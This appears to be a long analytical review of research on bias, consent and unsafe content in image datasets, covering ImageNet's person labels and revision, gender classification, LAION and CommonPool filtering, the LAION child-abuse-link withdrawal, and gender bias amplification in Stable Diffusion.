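ImageNet's maintainers were already working on the problem. On the dataset's website, Yang and colleagues say their project began on 1 September 2018, and Crawford and Paglen report that 1.2 million pictures of people became inaccessible in January 2019. The maintainers announced their revision on 17 September 2019, two days before the date on *Excavating AI*. The essay therefore cannot have started the revision, although the attention ImageNet Roulette attracted may have hastened it.

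Twelve graduate students from four countries read the labels and flagged the unsafe ones. A label was unsafe if it was offensive in itself or, like labels for religion and sexual orientation, could offend if misapplied. The team then looked for labels that a picture cannot show, using a psychological measure of how easily a word calls up an image.

| Outcome for the label | Number of labels | Examples |
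|---|---|---|
| Removed as unsafe | 1,593 | redneck, bastard |
| Removed as not visual enough | 1,081 | epileptic, amoralist, monolingual |
| Kept | 158 | professor, tennis player, rapper |

The 1,593 unsafe labels include sensitive terms as well as slurs, because the students flagged both. Even so, the maintainers rejected 94 percent of their own categories for people, which is the best confirmation that Crawford and Paglen were right about the list. Their essay had picked out striking examples, which could not show how common the problem was.

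The maintainers also asked crowdworkers to record the apparent gender, skin colour and age of people in the remaining categories. They thought it would be unethical to publish these labels for individual pictures, so they planned a web tool that would give users a set of images with the demographic balance they requested.

Olga Russakovsky, a member of the team, defended this practical approach in Princeton University's *Researchers devise approach to reduce biases in computer vision data sets*. She argued that researchers need large amounts of data and will use crowdworkers to get it, so they should work out how to do it more fairly. Crawford and Paglen had already rejected that kind of answer, arguing that deleting offensive terms or balancing skin tones is no easy technical fix because someone still decides what the images mean.

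### What the revision left behind

Luccioni and Crawford (2024) examined the 2021 revision of ImageNet in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*. Crawford was in effect reviewing the response to her own critique, but anyone with the dataset can check most of the findings.

Some of the remaining categories have harmless names but stereotyped pictures. "Rapper" contains only pictures of Black men, and "legal representative" contains only men in business suits. Labels such as "friend" and "stranger" are also still there, although they describe a relationship that a photograph of one person cannot show.

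Another 25,593 images from deleted categories stayed in the dataset because they had a second label. In many cases this did no harm, as when pictures of a "songstress" remained under "singer". But some pictures of a "cover girl" were left with only the label "G-string", and some of a "lover" with only "bosom".

Yang and colleagues defined an unsafe label and warned that a safe one might still not be "possible, useful, or ethical" to infer from a picture, so Luccioni and Crawford's complaint that the maintainers never defined safety is not quite fair. The more serious gap is that the students judged words, not pictures. "Sleeper" is an inoffensive word, but the category contains photographs of people asleep on trains and in bed, apparently taken without their knowledge.

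### Old copies and related datasets

The revised ImageNet only helps if developers use it, and Luccioni and Crawford found few who had. They surveyed 65 models from a popular online library, all pretrained on some version of the full ImageNet. (Pretraining is a general first round of training, after which other developers adapt the model to their own tasks.) Developers had trained 62 of the models on the 2011 version or on copies of it at Google and Microsoft, all with the old categories for people, and one on the revised version. Many of the models were older than the revision, but even among the 20 that came after it, only one used it.

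Smits and Wevers (2021), in *The agency of computer vision models as optical instruments*, argue that Crawford and Paglen's *Excavating AI* exaggerates the political intent behind the categories and underestimates how haphazard the choice was. That seems right, because the insulting categories were imported with a dictionary and there is no sign that anyone wanted them. Smits and Wevers add that almost no model trained on ImageNet would use them, because the competition included only 1,000 categories. Yang and colleagues count three kinds of person among those 1,000: baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. Smits and Wevers are right about the competition, but the 62 models in the later survey were trained on the full list.

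It is unclear how much the old labels affect finished products. Developers who adapt a pretrained model usually replace its labels with their own, so no user would see the word "loser". *9 Ways To See A Dataset* argues that the biases carry over anyway. They might, since an adapted model keeps much of what it learned before, but the survey counted versions of the dataset and did not measure effects.

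In *Large Datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) traced the same labels into other datasets that took their categories from WordNet. Tiny Images, a collection of 79 million small pictures, used a racial slur as a category name. Its makers withdrew the whole dataset after journalists reported on the paper. A dataset from the Chinese company Tencent still had at least 315 of the 1,593 labels that ImageNet's maintainers had flagged.

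### Pictures that no label could justify

Prabhu and Birhane's main audit covered the 1,000 competition categories, where the labels for people were harmless. They used models to estimate how many people were in each image, their ages and genders, and how likely the image was to be pornographic. They then used the results to pick out images by hand. They found pictures taken up women's skirts, voyeuristic beach photographs and images of exposed genitals. Many of the beach photographs were in categories such as "bikini", where the label was accurate.

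Prabhu and Birhane also tried to identify the women in the pictures with commercial face search engines, and found it easy. The women included teachers, medical professionals and professors. The researchers told the maintainers where the pictures were, but did not publish details that would have led more people to them.

Their table of large image datasets, which includes ImageNet, lists zero images with the subject's consent for every dataset. Some of these datasets relied on Creative Commons licences, but such a licence does not supply that consent, and neither does correcting the labels.

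In 2022, ImageNet's maintainers dealt with part of the privacy problem by releasing a version of the competition images with obscured faces. They had found 562,626 faces in 17 percent of the pictures. Models recognised objects in the new version almost as well as before, so most of the faces were evidently unnecessary. People may still be recognisable from their clothes or surroundings.

### The workers who checked the pictures

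Denton and colleagues studied fifteen papers, talks, slide decks and articles to see how ImageNet's makers and other researchers talked about the dataset. Li first hired Princeton undergraduates to check the pictures, but a colleague calculated that the work would take them 19 years. The makers instead used 49,000 workers in 167 countries through Mechanical Turk, which Li later called a "Godsend". The makers did not disclose what they paid the workers or which countries most of them came from.

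Smits and Wevers found that workers on Visual Genome, a later dataset that Li also supervised, could earn 6 to 8 dollars an hour if they worked without a break, at a time when the US federal minimum wage was 7.25 dollars. A 2010 talk about ImageNet included a slide with the question of whether the project was "exploiting chained prisoners", next to a cartoon of one. The talk's response was statistics showing that most workers on the platform also had full-time jobs and that most earned under 100 dollars a week there. Neither statistic shows whether the hourly pay was fair.

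According to Denton and colleagues, this way of organising the work rested on a theory of vision in which everyone sees the same thing in a picture, so it doesn't matter who the workers are and a majority vote can settle any disagreement. They call this an instance of Haraway's god trick. The theory does little harm when workers judge whether a picture shows a Burmese cat, but it fails for "snob", where the answer depends on who is looking.

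The evidence for this account comes from the people who ran the project. Denton and colleagues found hardly anything written by the workers, so nobody knows what the workers thought of the labels or whether any objected.

### Can software see gender?

The principle of rethinking binaries applies most directly to gender labels. Crawford and Paglen describe UTKFace, a set of over 20,000 faces in which every person is labeled either 0 for male or 1 for female. IBM's Diversity in Faces also allowed only two labels, which IBM got by asking three crowdworkers to guess.

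*The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) reviewed research papers on automatic gender recognition, the kind of software that Buolamwini and Gebru had tested. Nearly all the papers treated gender as having two values and most treated it as unchangeable, which excludes trans and non-binary people. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) then tested commercial services on 2,450 Instagram photographs with hashtags that stated a gender, such as "transman" or "nonbinary". The services correctly classified about 98 percent of the women but only about 70 percent of the trans men. They misclassified all the non-binary people because they had no label for them.

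Developers could add a third label, but the software would still have to assign it from appearance, and non-binary people have no common look. A classifier could only learn what the non-binary people in its training data looked like, perhaps their haircuts, and would then apply that stereotype to strangers. People know their own gender, just as they know whether they are in debt, but a photograph may not show either. Luccioni and Crawford quote a later paper by Keyes and colleagues, which argues that such systems do not discover the truth about identity but "naturalize a particular view of it".

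Recording the gender that viewers perceive can still be justified. Checking whether a dataset shows women mostly in kitchens requires some way of counting the women, and people who stereotype strangers also go by appearance. Yang and colleagues used perceived gender to calculate totals and acknowledged that it might not match a person's identity. In February 2020, Google stopped its image-labelling service from calling individuals "man" or "woman", on the grounds that appearance does not reveal gender. The two policies are compatible, because an error that has little effect on a total can still matter a great deal to the person mislabelled.

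Dataset creators can also ask people to state their own age and gender, as they did for the Casual Conversations dataset, whose participants agreed to take part and were paid. This gives an auditor better labels, but the auditor still cannot determine anyone else's gender from a photograph.

### Objections to the critics

In *Excavating “Excavating AI”*, Lyons (2020) shares many of Crawford and Paglen's aims but accuses them of errors and a double standard. Lyons helped create JAFFE, a set of photographs of ten Japanese women posing facial expressions. *Excavating AI* uses JAFFE as its first detailed example and describes its purpose as helping machines to recognise emotions. Lyons replies that he and his colleagues took the photographs in 1996 to study how people perceive expressions, and that they did not train any learning algorithm in their original article. Other researchers later turned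 JAFFE into a training set.

Lyons also denies that JAFFE assumed a fixed link between a woman's expression and her true feelings. He points out that its makers always described the expressions as posed. This complaint is only partly fair, because Crawford and Paglen mention that the women were acting. But Lyons knows better than they do why he made the photographs, and their mistake shows the risk of inferring people's intentions from a dataset's structure. The mistake does not affect the findings about ImageNet, which the maintainers' own count supports.

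The double standard concerns consent. The women in the JAFFE pictures had agreed to their use in non-commercial research. Crawford and Paglen exhibited the pictures at the Fondazione Prada, an art foundation in Milan, and at a Prada event in a Paris restaurant. Photographs of the exhibitions spread online, and Lyons found one for sale at Getty Images that clearly showed one woman's face. She was shocked when he told her. Crawford had said that anyone who recognised themselves could ask for removal. Lyons answers that consent has to come beforehand.

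The foundation claimed that the exhibitions were non-commercial scientific research, but the one in Milan charged for entry and sold a catalogue. Lyons has an interest in the matter as JAFFE's co-creator, but he is right about consent. Crawford and Paglen had condemned ImageNet for classifying people "without their consent or participation". They deserve criticism for breaking their own rule, but the rule should still be kept.

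Brown (2025), in *Ethics and AI Classification*, raises a more philosophical difficulty, which is that Crawford never makes clear whether anyone could classify people fairly. Brown finds five different arguments in her book *Atlas of AI* (2021):

- The categories are bad, and enough work could make them good.
- The categories reflect an unjust society, which would have to change too.
- People are not things, so we should either not classify them or do it in a way that respects them, for instance with their consent.
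- All classification exercises power, so adding more genders to a list would not remove the problem.
- Turning people into data strips away their context and reduces differences of quality to numbers.

Only the first three of the five arguments allow for a remedy. Brown thinks Crawford relies most on the argument from power. The evidence from ImageNet better supports the more modest arguments. The maintainers improved the list by deleting 2,674 categories, but the "rapper" category shows that a better list can still leave stereotypes in the pictures.

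The argument from power may be true, but it applies to "tennis player" as much as to "loser", so it can't be used to decide which of the two to delete. An example in *Excavating AI* itself suggests why that matters. The Library of Congress filed books on gay subjects under "Abnormal Sexual Relations, Including Sexual Crimes" until 1972, when it changed the classification after years of campaigning by gay librarians and their allies. The new classification was presumably an exercise of power too, but the campaigners had good reason to prefer it.

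## Who is in the web-scraped datasets behind image generators, and who is filtered out?

Web-scraped datasets have no list of categories like ImageNet's, so auditors sample captions, search for particular words or run other models on the data. They also study the filters used to select which scraped pictures to keep.

### From web page to dataset

The best-documented of these datasets come from LAION, a non-profit that the German high school teacher Christoph Schuhmann founded in 2021. OpenAI had trained CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits a picture, on 400 million image–text pairs that it never released. LAION wanted an open equivalent of that dataset. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) describes how LAION started from the archives of Common Crawl, a US non-profit that saves copies of public web pages. The April 2021 archive alone covered 3.1 billion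 pages.

LAION's program searched the pages for images with alt text and recorded each image's address and alt text. It then discarded the pairs that CLIP scored as a poor match. The resulting dataset, LAION-400M, had 413,871,335 pairs from pages crawled between 2014 and 2021. LAION-5B followed in 2022 with 5.85 billion pairs, filtered from about 50 billion using CLIP. Its sponsors included Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion.

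CommonPool, which has 12.8 billion pairs, was built for a different purpose, as the raw material for DataComp, a competition to design better filters. Its makers therefore left the caption-matching step to the competitors. This lets researchers compare the pairs before and after filtering, as Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) did in *Who's in and who's out?*

The published sizes of these datasets overstate how many different pictures a model learns from. LAION's datasets contain links, so anyone training on them has to download the pictures from the original sites. By late 2023, about 30 percent of the links one researcher checked were dead. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) cites work that found nearly 30 percent of the image-text pairs in the English part of LAION-5B are duplicates.

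Alt text also affects who is represented in these datasets, because pictures without it are excluded. Site owners who write alt text therefore contribute more pictures than those who don't. Hong and colleagues cite a survey of a million popular home pages in which 22.1 percent of the images had no alt text.

A small number of websites supply many of the images in these datasets. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) counted the sources of about 1.2 billion LAION-5B images that had English captions and a passable score for beauty. The 25 most common web domains supplied about 36 percent of them. Most of these domains were shopping platforms such as Shopify, stock photo agencies such as Getty Images and web hosts such as WordPress. Shops and image hosts were also among the most common kinds of site in CommonPool. Many of the people in these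 datasets are probably there because someone used their picture to sell something.

### What auditors found in the captions

In September 2021, soon after LAION-400M came out, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe tried LAION's search page for the dataset. Harmless words such as "aunty", "Latina" and "Nigerian" returned pornography, and some results depicted sexual violence. The page used CLIP to choose its results, so the search could have been at fault instead of the data. The researchers therefore searched the captions directly for "desi" (a word for people and things from South Asia), "Latina" and "nun". They counted how many matching entries also had one of seven words, including "porn", "sex", "hot" and "adult", in the caption or web address.

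| Word in caption | Captions | Share with a sexual word | Share of those that LAION had tagged "unlikely" to be unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 34% | 79% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28% | 38% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16% | 59% |

This count is rough because it would include a nun costume sold in adult sizes, and the audit gives no rate for captions in general to compare it with. LAION had estimated that under 1 percent of the dataset was unsafe. Both figures could be right, since the average over 400 million pairs can differ greatly from the rate in a small group.

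Some developers argued that such faults matter less as a dataset grows, because the good captions outweigh the bad ones. *Into the LAION's Den* tested whether the bad ones at least become rarer. The researchers took 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B. They used a hate-speech detector that gave each caption three separate probabilities, for being hateful, targeting a person or group, and being aggressive. Captions with any probability above 0.5 made up 0.298 percent of the sample from the smaller dataset and 0.344 percent of the sample from the larger one.

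Hateful captions were rare in both datasets, but the rate rose from 298 per 100,000 captions in the smaller one to 344 in the larger. The paper's headline figure of about 12 percent is a cautious estimate of the relative increase, because it compares the upper end of the margin of error for the smaller dataset with the lower end for the larger.

Size may not have caused the increase. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that LAION's looser caption filter for the larger dataset could also explain it. The detector also has weaknesses. It gave a 0.9 probability of hate to a headline complaining that Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, which many readers would call partisan. Nobody had checked how well it handled different varieties of English, although earlier research had found that models trained on hate-speech datasets label African American English as abusive too often.

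Both audits looked for offensive material. *SoUnD Framework* (Díaz, Dev and colleagues, 2024) sets out a more general procedure. An auditor first examines who is in the data by counting people and signs of identity, such as names for social groups or apparent age. The auditor then measures sexual, violent or otherwise sensitive content and records where the data came from. Finally, the auditor combines the results, for instance by comparing how often different groups appear beside sexual content.

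Díaz and colleagues examined captions containing words for queer identities in LAION-400M. The most common topics for captions with "lesbian" were adult videos and pornography, while those for "transgender" included social issues and discrimination. A developer might respond by deleting all sexual content, which would improve how the group is depicted but could remove nearly half the instances of some identity words. Díaz and colleagues suggest adding other material to make up for the loss, or labelling the sexual content so that a model learns to recognise it without producing it.

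The procedure covers who appears and how they are depicted, but not whether anyone in the pictures had a say. It has no fixed list of groups to count because the words people use for themselves change. An auditor working from a thirty-year-old list of disability terms would miss much of what people write today.

### Matching captions with pictures

CLIP turns a picture and its caption into two lists of numbers of the same length. The filter treats the lists as arrows and calculates the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It keeps pairs that score above a cut-off, which LAION set at 0.3 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for the English part of LAION-5B. DataComp's standard version keeps the best-scoring 30 percent of CommonPool.

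The developers chose these cut-offs by training models on the filtered data and testing them. One of the main tests was how well a model sorted ImageNet's pictures into their categories, so ImageNet still influences which pictures developers keep, even though nobody uses its labels as captions. No one tested whether the filter treated groups of people alike. OpenAI's documentation for CLIP had ruled out any use of the model in deployed systems, and filtering a commercial generator's training data is arguably such a use.

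Hong and colleagues applied the filter to a 12.8-million-pair version of CommonPool and compared the share of each kind of pair that it kept. The filter was designed to keep 30 percent of pairs overall.

The CLIP filter passed 48 percent of the English captions in a random sample but only about 20 percent of captions in all other languages combined, which raised the English share from 35.5 percent to about 57 percent. Among the other languages, Spanish, Dutch and French had the highest pass rates. OpenAI had trained CLIP on English text, so the filter can reject a picture with an accurate caption as a mismatch if the caption is in a language CLIP handles poorly. Web domains from non-Western countries also had lower pass rates. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English captions, the gap between Western and non-Western countries was smaller and sometimes disappeared, so language explains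 a good part of it.

To compare genders, Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's face-analysis software on 100,000 pictures and used the roughly 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. Faces labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42 percent before filtering and by 64 percent afterwards. Because such software is less reliable for some groups, they also compared each face with photographs of people who had stated their own gender and race. By this method, 25 percent of women's pictures and 28 percent of men's passed the filter. Among children and teenagers, girls' pictures passed more often than boys', but pictures of women in their sixties passed less often than those of men the same age.

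The paper calls this pattern "exclusion amplification", in which groups that were already scarce lose a larger share of their pictures. The term fits language and gender better than race. By the second method, white faces made up 66.8 percent of the sample, but pass rates were lowest for Asian faces, followed by white, Latino and then Black faces. The filter therefore slightly raised the share of Black faces. But 35 percent of pictures of Black men passed, compared with 29 percent of those of Black women, a wider gap than the one between men and women overall.

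Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than those with other identity words. Many of these captions come from pornographic sites, so they may have failed because such sites fill their alt text with search terms that do not describe the picture, but the study did not test this. Captions that mentioned women passed relatively often, at a rate of 61 percent. The words associated with higher pass rates followed gender stereotypes: "queen" and "girl" in captions about women, and "technology", "career" and even "person" in captions about men.

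None of these comparisons shows that CLIP would reject a picture because of who is in it. Sites differ in how carefully they write alt text, and stock photo agencies, which depend on accurate descriptions, had by far the highest pass rate of any kind of site. A group that appears mostly on personal blogs would lose pictures even under a fair test of whether captions match. Either cause would have the same effect on the dataset, but the remedies differ, since a better model would fix a bias in CLIP but would not help people whose photographs have poor captions.

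### Removing unsafe pictures

Safety filters can fail by keeping material they should remove or by removing material they should keep. LAION's filter for LAION-5B estimated how likely each picture was to be unsafe, using only the picture itself. LAION reported 96.1 percent accuracy on 3,000 test pictures. If that error rate held across all 5.85 billion pictures, the filter would have misclassified almost 230 million of them.

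A filter that checks only pictures misses hateful captions. Birhane and colleagues found that about 6 percent of the pictures LAION's filter rated as probably unsafe had hateful captions, compared with 0.24 percent of the rest. But only about 3 percent of the dataset was rated unsafe, so removing all of those pictures would still leave more than half of the hateful captions. Some of the worst captions, including threats of sexual violence against women, accompanied inoffensive pictures. Checking the text as well would be an obvious improvement.

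CommonPool's makers checked both text and pictures, but much of what they were checking for still got through. Hong and colleagues looked up the websites behind 400,000 pairs and found that 4,104 came from sites that the internet company Cloudflare classes as pornographic, violent or extremist. They read the captions of these and judged 211 to be sexually explicit. At that rate, the whole of CommonPool would contain nearly 7 million explicit captions. The true number is probably higher, since they examined only English text from sites that Cloudflare had flagged. Caption matching removed 200 of the 211, which suggests that most of those captions did not match their pictures. It does not solve the problem, because an explicit caption can accurately describe an explicit picture.

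### Scoring pictures for beauty

Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on LAION-Aesthetics, the subset of LAION-5B images that a model called the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor scored at least 4.5 out of 10. Companies have also used the predictor to select pictures for internal datasets, and researchers use it to judge generated images.

Taylor and colleagues traced how Schuhmann made the predictor, using code, blog posts and an unlisted video they found through LAION's chat server. He trained it to predict the ratings that people had given to three collections of pictures:

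| Collection | Pictures | Where the pictures came from | Who rated them | Average ratings per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis (2012) | 255,530 | An English-language photography contest site | Members of the site | 210 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (2022) | 146,372 | An early image generator | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| LAION-Logos (2022) | 26,730 | LAION-5B | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1.5 |

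The ratings do not all measure the same thing. Contest members judged how well a photograph suited a theme, so a score for a picture on the theme of fear cannot be compared with one for a picture of the sky. The contest data also recorded how much voters disagreed, which was most about unconventional pictures, but Schuhmann's model learned only the average scores. He chose the model's design and how much weight to give each collection by looking at the results, and said in the video that he had followed his "subjective taste". He asked for volunteers to improve the model, but LAION had released no successor by January 2026.

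Taylor and colleagues examined the roughly 625,000 pictures in LAION-Aesthetics that scored at least 6.5, a subset that researchers often use to refine generators, to see whose pictures the predictor tends to score highly. They compared how often each word appeared in the pictures' captions with how often it would be expected to appear by chance. Of all the identity words they tested, "woman" and "women" were the most over-represented, appearing in 15,706 captions. Captions that mentioned men, Jews, Muslims or LGBTQ people were less common than expected. Only 102 contained "gay", 20 contained "lesbian", 9 contained "transgender" and none contained "non-binary".

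The top-scoring pictures also came from different websites. The 25 most common domains supplied about 52 percent of them, and sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt and 500px, replaced many of the shops. Taylor and colleagues point out that these people have been losing work to image generators, so a high score doesn't necessarily benefit them, or the women in the pictures. Taylor and colleagues link the result for women to the "male gaze", art critics' term for a tradition of painting women for the pleasure of male viewers. The caption counts are consistent with that reading but don't establish it, since they cover only how many captions mention women, not how the women look or what they are doing.

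The researchers also scored 249,351 images of works in the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached 6.5, and a third of those were Japanese woodblock prints. These are some of the museum's departments:

| Department | Images | Median score | Images scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 |
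| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor has an "imperial gaze", which judges art by white Western taste. But the predictor appears to favour flat, realistic pictures over photographs of objects, and this simpler explanation fits the figures at least as well. Taylor and colleagues themselves suggest that it might partly explain the result. Greek and Roman art, the supposed foundation of the Western tradition, had the lowest median score in the museum, and European sculpture scored about the same as African, American and Oceanian art.

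Their test on paintings, most of them by Western artists, supports this. Of 214 street scenes by the French painter Edouard Cortès, 208 scored at least 6.5, compared with one of 762 works by Picasso and none of 479 by Dalí. A preference for realism can still harm some cultures more than others. If most of a people's art consists of carvings, masks or textiles, a filter that favours landscapes in oil will remove most of it, whatever the filter's maker intended.

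### LAION's withdrawal and re-release

On 19 December 2023, LAION took its datasets offline after the press reported that LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research centre on the misuse of technology, had found the links. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), he set out to measure how much of this material had been available to models trained on LAION-5B.

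Thiel relied mainly on digital fingerprints. Child protection organisations keep databases of fingerprints from known illegal images, and a computer can check a picture against them without anyone looking at it. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may legally view such images, confirmed matches where it could. The researchers did not view any abuse material themselves, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. The study validated 1,008 links.

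In its statement that day, LAION (2023) said it had filtered the data for illegal content before release and was temporarily withdrawing the datasets "in an abundance of caution". Following a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it added that European law required the immediate deletion of such data. LAION later complained that it had learned of the study from a journalist one day before publication, although the researchers had known about the problem for weeks or months.

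LAION released a revised dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. It had checked its records against more than 16 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, as well as Thiel's. LAION (2024) reported removing 2,236 links as a result, including Thiel's 1,008. It also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported for exposing children's private information. The new dataset has 5.5 billion pairs and comes in two versions, one of which also leaves out most pornography.

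LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says many of the links were probably dead. It is an upper bound only for images the organisations already knew about, because the lists of fingerprints don't include images that nobody has reported. Thiel had guessed that the true total was two to five times what he found.

Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. Thiel praised LAION's improvements but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. An older version of Stable Diffusion, which Stanford had called the most popular model for making explicit images, remained easy to obtain until that week, when its distributor, Runway ML, took it down.

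### Did LAION ignore the earlier audit?

Klein and D'Ignazio use this episode to illustrate their principle about emotion and embodiment, which is to value what people know from their own lives. They write that research teams led by Black women first documented misogyny, racism and pornography in datasets such as LAION's, and that LAION took note only when the work was "replicated by white researchers at Stanford". They see this as part of a pattern in which AI researchers dismiss Black women's concerns until someone from a dominant group confirms them.

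*Data Feminism for AI* gets the order of events right, but the Stanford study was not a replication. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe had searched LAION-400M for ordinary words and reported pornography, slurs and stereotypes. In the Stanford study, Thiel examined LAION-5B, a different and much larger dataset, by matching fingerprints of known illegal images. He did not repeat their searches or measure misogyny or racism. LAION withdrew its datasets because of the illegal images, so *Data Feminism for AI* attributes the withdrawal to the wrong finding.

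Thiel's account of how the study began also suggests that it was not a replication. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that an outside party had brought his team suspicious content after failing to get anyone to act on it. The sample produced no matches, but it prompted the team to look for a better method. He described earlier evidence of illegal images in the dataset as anecdotal, because nobody had tried to measure it.

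Hong and colleagues credit the 2021 audit with the argument that neural-network filters cannot guarantee the removal of illegal images. LAION reached the same conclusion in 2024 and recommended fingerprint lists instead. Its leaders knew well before the withdrawal that the data might contain such images, according to a 404 Media report based on LAION's public chats and reproduced in the AI Incident Database. LAION-400M was still available for researchers to study in 2023, two years after the audit, and LAION did not withdraw its data until Stanford published its findings.

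It is harder to say whether the researchers' race affected LAION's response. The Stanford finding differed from the earlier one in ways that would have forced a response no matter who reported it. Possessing child abuse images is a crime in most countries, while stereotypes and most pornography are legal. A data protection authority and the international press were also involved within a day. Supporting Klein and D'Ignazio's explanation would require evidence that LAION treated similar complaints differently depending on who made them.

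There is better evidence that proving the problem took institutional power. Thiel could prove it because Stanford already had access to a fingerprinting service and working relationships with child protection organisations. Searching for such images without that access is illegal, so an independent researcher with the same suspicion could not have gathered the same proof. The unnamed party who approached Stanford had evidently found that a warning without institutional backing achieved little.

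### What commercial developers disclose

Outsiders could discover all of this because LAION and DataComp published their data, but most commercial developers don't publish theirs. By 2023, as Birhane and colleagues complained, OpenAI had said little about the data behind its DALL-E generators, and Google had said little about the data behind Imagen and Parti. Stability AI was more open at first and named LAION as a source for early versions of Stable Diffusion, but its 2024 documentation for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large mentions only "a wide variety of data, including synthetic data and filtered publicly available data".

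Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) treated the Stanford finding as an extreme example of developers' general failure to keep or share clear records of their training data. Little had changed by January 2026, when Taylor and colleagues wrote that it was difficult to tell how far current generators rely on LAION's datasets, because developers had become cautious about disclosing what they train on. They suggest that lawsuits and criticism may be the reason. If so, audits of public datasets have had the unwelcome effect of encouraging secrecy, since a company can avoid this kind of scrutiny by publishing nothing.

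So nobody outside these companies can say whether their data are better or worse than LAION's. Thiel suspected that other generators had the same problem with illegal images to varying degrees. A company with more money than LAION could afford better filters and license pictures from agencies, but it could equally use the same caption matching and beauty scores. Some have used LAION's own predictor to produce those scores. The audits of LAION and CommonPool are good evidence about what scraping and filtering tend to produce, but weaker evidence about any particular product on sale in 2026.

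Díaz and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document where their data came from and how they checked it for bias. That should at least make companies examine their data. But Hong and colleagues could not have compared pass rates from a written description, nor could Thiel have matched fingerprints, because both tasks required access to the data. Díaz and colleagues work at Google, and they also used two public datasets to demonstrate their method.

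## How much of the bias in generated images comes from the training data?

Training data explains much of the gender bias in early versions of Stable Diffusion, through both who is in the pictures and how people wrote the captions. Researchers could establish this because they had LAION's data, but they don't have the training data for most commercial generators.

The share of each group in the training images is only one possible cause of a skewed result. Captions may mention gender only when it is unusual, and the text encoder may have learned associations from other data. The wording of the prompt and any tuning after the main training also affect the result. Some companies rewrite users' prompts before passing them to the generator.

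### Measuring bias amplification

A generator amplifies a bias if its output is more skewed than its training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) measured this for 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*. For each occupation, they randomly sampled 500 training pictures whose captions named the occupation and generated 500 pictures with each of four prompts that didn't mention gender. They used CLIP, the model behind LAION's caption filter, to label faces male or female. Seven people also labeled 200 of the pictures, and CLIP agreed with the majority on 98 percent of them.

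If T is the percentage of women in the training pictures and G is the percentage in the generated ones, amplification in percentage points is

|G − 50| − |T − 50|

A positive result means that the generated pictures are further from an even split than the training pictures. Women made up 20.6 percent of the engineers in the training pictures, which is 29.4 points from an even split. Version 1.5 produced these results for engineers:

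| Prompt | Women in generated pictures (%) | Distance from 50 | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of the face of an engineer | 10.6 | 39.4 | 10.0 |
| A portrait photo of an engineer | 0.6 | 49.4 | 20.0 |
| A photo of an engineer smiling | 1.6 | 48.4 | 19.0 |
| A photo of an engineer at work | 0.0 | 50.0 | 20.6 |

The average for engineers is 17.4 points. Across all occupations and prompts, it was 12.07 points for version 1.5 and 12.57 for version 1.4.

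### How captions explain most of it

This result is puzzling because training rewards a model for fitting its data, not for exaggerating it. Seshadri and colleagues found that the captions explain most of the exaggeration. People often mention gender when it goes against expectations. Captions gave the gender of 68 percent of the female mechanics in the training pictures but only 30 percent of the male ones.

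A user who types "mechanic" is therefore using the kind of caption that mostly accompanies pictures of men. The same is true of "engineer". About 40 percent of the engineers were women when the caption mentioned gender, compared with about 10 percent when it did not. The 10 percent figure is close to the share of women the generator produced for the "face" prompt, although the other three prompts produced far fewer women.

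Captions also differ from prompts in meaning. In many training captions, "president" meant the head of a company or club, while the generator usually drew a head of state. For a fairer comparison, Seshadri and colleagues excluded captions that mentioned gender and used a language model to find the captions most similar to each prompt. The table shows the average amplification that remained, in percentage points.

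| Training captions used for comparison | Version 1.4 | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Captions that do not mention gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| The 500 captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Similar captions that do not mention gender | 4.35 | 3.59 |

About a third of the apparent amplification remained after both adjustments. The researchers then removed the mismatch completely by using the training captions as prompts for version 1.4. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points, or 2.05 points for captions that did not mention gender. So when the prompts resemble the captions, the generator mostly reproduces the proportions in its training data.

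The adjustment moves most of the blame from the model to the habits of the people who wrote the captions, but it doesn't change what users get. Someone who asks version 1.5 for an engineer will still see few women or none. Counting the women in the pictures would have missed the cause, which shows why data feminism's principle about context is useful.

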